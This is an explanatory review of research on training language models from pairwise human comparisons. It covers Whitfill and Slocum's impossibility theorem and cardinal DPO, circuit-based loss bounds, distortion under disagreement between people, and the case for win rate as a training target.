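*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares each move an agent makes across a grid with an optimal policy. The share of optimal moves is lower on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles, and it falls steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. This share is easy to interpret, but it counts every suboptimal move equally, whether the move adds one step to the route or twenty.

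## Training language models on pairwise comparisons

Developers usually train language models on judgements that count every improvement equally, whatever its size. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to give higher rewards to the responses people prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to earn a high average reward. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), most large training pipelines still rely mainly on such pairwise comparisons.

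For each prompt, a language model gives a probability distribution over responses, so choosing between two models means choosing between two lotteries. The training data contain only the order of the responses to each prompt.

### Winning two prompts out of three

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, which is an improvement worth 100. Model B is better on the other two prompts, but each improvement is worth only 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is better by 99.6 in total. If the medical improvement were worth only 0.3, model B would be better in total, but the comparison results would be the same.

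Their Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. No algorithm that uses only such comparisons can select the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every preference over models that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. A model is feasible if the developer could reach it by training, which usually means that it stays close to the pretrained model.

To prove the theorem, Whitfill and Slocum suppose that only two models are feasible and that they differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one and the second better on the other. The developer prefers the model that is better on the prompt they care about more. Whichever prompt that is, they would mark the same response as better on each prompt. The algorithm therefore receives the same data in both cases and selects the same model, which is the wrong model in one case. Collecting more comparisons doesn't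 help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preference as the developer's own, and the proof uses two preferences that one developer might have, so the argument doesn't involve disagreement between people.

The proof works even if we know which gambles the developer would accept between responses to the same prompt. We could use those gambles to calibrate utilities for each prompt, but each prompt would then have its own unit. Whitfill and Slocum show that a preference over models requires a common unit. We can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing the preference, but if we rescale the rewards, we must multiply them all by the same positive number. To find the common unit, we need to know how much improvement on one prompt would make up for a loss on another.

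The problem disappears if one feasible model is at least as good as every other on all prompts, since that model is best whatever the weights. Whitfill and Slocum looked for evidence of trade-offs in a training run that used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start, which in DPO means that training had shifted the odds towards the worse response. They conclude that training trades prompts against each other arbitrarily. Some of the 27% could also come from labelling mistakes or from failure to generalise to new prompts.

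### Choice frequencies as strength of preference

RLHF does get cardinal values out of comparisons, by assuming that people choose partly at random. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone chooses response a over response b depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3%. We can also use the formula to calculate the difference in reward from how often a response wins. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this as one way standard training picks up strength of preference from labels that appear to show only which response is preferred.

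If the Bradley–Terry model were correct for the three prompts, repeated comparisons would be enough to identify model A. Its medical answer would win almost every time, while model B's two improvements would each win only 55% of the time. Theorem 4.1 rules out this solution by assuming that every label records the true preference.

Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose a response can be a poor guide to how much it matters. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice can both win almost every time, because both improvements are easy to recognise. The Bradley–Terry model would then assign them equal value. The calibration procedure instead measures an improvement by the risks someone would take to get it, and a person who always prefers the corrected spelling may still refuse to risk anything for it.

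Large differences are hard to measure even when the model is correct. A response that is worse by 10 wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that is worse by 20 wins about once in 485 million. No realistic dataset could distinguish an improvement worth 20 from one worth 100. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so we can't observe how often one response beats the other. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but that doesn't help if spelling corrections and safety corrections both nearly always win.

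Another of their objections is weaker. They found that the values people put on improvements were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution, and took this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But the model's logistic curve describes the noise when someone compares the same two responses repeatedly. It doesn't require the differences in value between pairs of responses to follow any particular distribution.

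### Asking people to name a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers for cardinal values directly. They collected over 25,000 judgements by showing five labellers pairs of responses and asking for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. One pair with a high value, 6.34, answered a question about common data structures. One response explained several, and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a low value, 0.13, contained two accurate explanations of "nuclear family". The labellers reported that naming a price took 6–10% longer than marking the better response.

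The new training method fits rewards so that the difference in reward between two responses matches the stated price. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses, the feasible model with the highest average fitted reward is always the most preferred one. They also adapted DPO to use prices and called the result cardinal DPO.

Cardinal DPO predicted prices in held-out judgements with 55.92% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. The price labels therefore contain a consistent signal that the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model together don't capture. But cardinal DPO has an advantage at predicting prices because it was trained on them, so the result doesn't show that the prices measure utility correctly.

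| Test | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranks two responses correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with each pair weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The test in the first row matches the theorem most closely. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. In the 48 of 401 cases where the methods chose differently, cardinal DPO selected a model at least as good as the alternative 92% of the time, compared with 33% for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this test and expanded the one with promising results, so cardinal DPO's true advantage may be smaller.

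The other rows come from training a language model with seven billion parameters. Cardinal DPO was barely better at ranking responses overall, but it did better on pairs with high prices and worse on matters of style, as we would expect if it concentrates on important improvements. It gained 2.1 percentage points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that counts how often a model's responses beat GPT-4's. Whitfill and Slocum describe this gain as winning almost 55% more battles and report no significance test for it. Arena-Hard counts every win equally, so a model would get no extra credit for avoiding a dangerous medical error.

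In a simulation where a reward model supplied the true utilities, cardinal DPO achieved an average reward 50% higher than DPO's. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000. This suggests that cardinal labels could be worth collecting even if they cost several times as much, but the simulated labels had none of the errors that people make when they name a price.

Using prices as utilities requires several assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each dollar is worth the same to a labeller, however much they have already spent. Suppose a labeller has $1,000 and their utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth. They would pay at most $393 for an improvement worth 0.5 units of utility and $632 for one worth a full unit, so doubling the benefit would raise the price by only 61%. The distortion is negligible for a few dollars, but it could be serious for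 an error that endangers someone's life.

The labellers also never paid anything, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and actual willingness to pay. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives people a reason to answer honestly by letting them bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI models. The researchers select one model at random, and anyone who bid at least its cost price gets access at that price. Bidding higher can't raise the price, so people do best by bidding exactly what the subscription is worth to them. This method gives a value for each model, but Whitfill and Slocum needed one for each response.

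Finally, the theorem concerns one developer's preferences, but the prices came from five labellers. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This assumes that, on average, the labellers care equally about improvements, and that differences in their prices reflect only how they use money. On a separate sample, the labellers' judgements matched about 67% of the time.

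Many datasets use grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" instead of prices. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* turns these grades into probabilities, for example by treating "slightly better" as a 60% preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats them as ordered categories, and its reward models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that the steps between grades don't have a fixed size. A response that corrects every spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous advice might both be graded "significantly better" than the alternative.

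In their conclusion, Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring cardinal values from choices between lotteries, which would extend the calibration procedure to language models. For example, we could ask a developer what chance of correcting the medical error would be as good as correcting both spelling mistakes for certain.

### How much worse the selected model can be

Theorem 4.1 shows that comparisons can lead to the wrong model, but not how much worse that model might be. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that it can be much worse. The paper represents a pretrained model as a set of circuits, each with its own way of answering queries, and assumes that further training changes only which circuit handles which query. The model can't tell all queries apart, so it has to treat many of them alike.

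The following example uses the same rankings as one of theirs. The model has three circuits and has to use the same circuit for all three queries.

| Circuit | Utility on query 1 | Utility on query 2 | Utility on query 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

RLHF selects the circuit with the highest Borda count in this setting, so it selects A. C has the highest total utility even though it isn't the best circuit for any query. If C were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, the rankings would be the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3 and A would be the right choice.

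Theorem 3.3 applies to any pretrained model and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons. For some set of utilities, the best achievable model has an average utility at least on the order of √m times that of the trained model, where m is the number of circuits. This holds even if the developer can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training, and even if the utilities for each query lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the circuits. The theorem requires that the queries far outnumber both the circuits and the internal representations that the model uses to sort queries. The full bound also depends on how many different ways of sorting queries the model can learn.

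A simplified version of the proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose there are 100 circuits and the model can't distinguish between queries. We divide the queries into ten equal groups. Queries in group 1 rank circuit 1 first, those in group 2 rank circuit 2 first, and so on. All queries rank the remaining circuits in the same order. Any algorithm given these rankings must use at least one of the first ten circuits at most a tenth of the time.

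Suppose the trained model neglects circuit 7. We can then choose utilities that fit the rankings but make circuit 7 worth almost 1 on the queries in group 7, where all other circuits are worth almost nothing. On the other queries, every circuit is worth about 0.01. Always using circuit 7 gives an average utility of about 0.109, but the trained model's average is at most about 0.019, less than a fifth as much.

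The queries take the place of voters here, so the loss doesn't require people to disagree. But the utilities in the proof are chosen based on what the algorithm does. The proof shows that no algorithm is safe in every case, but it doesn't show how often a loss of this size occurs in practice.

Random errors in people's choices don't necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of choosing a over b is u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)). Multiplying both utilities by 100 leaves this chance unchanged, so the frequencies contain no information about how much a query matters. The loss can then be of the order of m instead of √m. A small amount of cardinal data does help, since an existing voting method keeps the loss below a constant factor with a number of cardinal queries that grows only as (log m)².

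Zhao and colleagues think that RLHF discourages careful reasoning for the same reason that it rejects circuit C. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking, where the model reconsiders an earlier step, and one without. The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This confirms that backtracking can lose comparisons when it turns out to be unnecessary. Because both answers were correct, the experiment left out cases where backtracking would have won by preventing a mistake.

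### Losses from combining people's preferences

Disagreement between people causes a separate loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any model could give users to the average utility that the trained model gives them. The paper assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a number β that multiplies the differences in utility. A higher β means people more reliably choose the response they prefer.

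If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. For example, suppose β is 5 and about 2.5% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses its favourite, while the majority chooses almost at random, slightly favouring the other responses. The two effects cancel, so every response wins half its comparisons. The minority's favourite has 2.5 times the average utility of any other response, but no method can identify it from those win rates.

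Nash learning from human feedback looks for a distribution of responses that no permitted alternative beats on average, and it achieves the best possible distortion. RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large. It can grow exponentially with β if the trained model has to stay close to the original, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

If a single person repeated each comparison many times, the distortion would be 1, because the Bradley–Terry model would recover that person's utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that DPO ranks responses by a form of Borda count, which agrees with the reward when everyone has the same reward function. When reward functions differ, anonymous comparisons can't even determine how the responses rank by average reward. In one of the paper's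 examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, though both long and short ones have a higher average reward.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the best possible bound to every group in a chosen collection at once, even if the groups overlap. Their method can give different responses to members of different groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, it reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08. They also note that as β grows, choices follow the order of people's utilities more closely, until they no longer show how strongly anyone prefers one response to another, so more reliable labellers can make the guarantee worse.

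### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that developers who have only comparisons should aim for a high win rate. A model's win rate is the chance that people prefer its response over a fixed opponent's response to the same prompt. Comparing every model with the same opponent prevents the cycles that head-to-head comparisons can produce.

Zhang and Ranganath require a score to meet two conditions. If there is only one prompt and each side always gives the same response, the score must increase with the probability p that people prefer the model's response. The score must also satisfy the averaging rule for prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses, so that each case counts in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that a score meets both conditions exactly when it is the average of h(p) for some increasing function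 h. Ordinary win rate is the case where h(p) = p.

The choice of h determines how the score weighs one improvement against another. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, setting h(p) to the logarithm of p/(1 − p) gives the language model's average reward minus the opponent's, and model A scores higher in the example with the medical question. But if people choose without error, p is always 0 or 1. Model B then scores higher in a direct comparison whatever h is, because it wins two prompts out of three. On a single prompt, an error-free win rate is the same as a percentile score with the opponent's responses as the baseline, so it also has an implicit utility function.

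Zhang and Ranganath's proof doesn't conflict with Theorem 4.1, because their conditions require the same h for every prompt. They do allow a developer to give prompts he considers more important, such as medical questions, more weight in the distribution of prompts, but he can't get those weights from the comparisons. A single weight for each prompt also can't distinguish a dangerous error from a spelling mistake in answers to the same question. Win rate may be the best target that comparisons alone can justify, but optimizing it can still produce a model the developer likes less.

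Zhang and Ranganath tested three choices of h on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and none consistently gave higher win rates than the others. How well training reduced the loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of h did. For a developer who wants a high win rate, improving the training process may therefore matter more than choosing the right h. The experiments measured only win rate, so they couldn't detect whether some choice of h led to fewer serious errors.

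The 2026 survey gives another reason to keep using comparisons, which is that people use numerical scales inconsistently. In its analysis of one dataset, scores added only a little to what comparisons already showed about which response people preferred overall. But the analysis tested how well each kind of feedback recovers that preference. It did not test how well they show whether an improvement on one prompt matters more than an improvement on another, which Whitfill and Slocum's example requires knowing.

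*GOPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach to the mismatch from Whitfill and Slocum. Because reward models usually learn from comparisons, it treats the size of their rewards as unreliable and trains the language model on their order instead. This is sensible if the sizes are mostly noise. But the numbers the method assigns to ranks then act as utilities, so a second-ranked response loses the same amount whether it contains a spelling mistake or dangerous advice.
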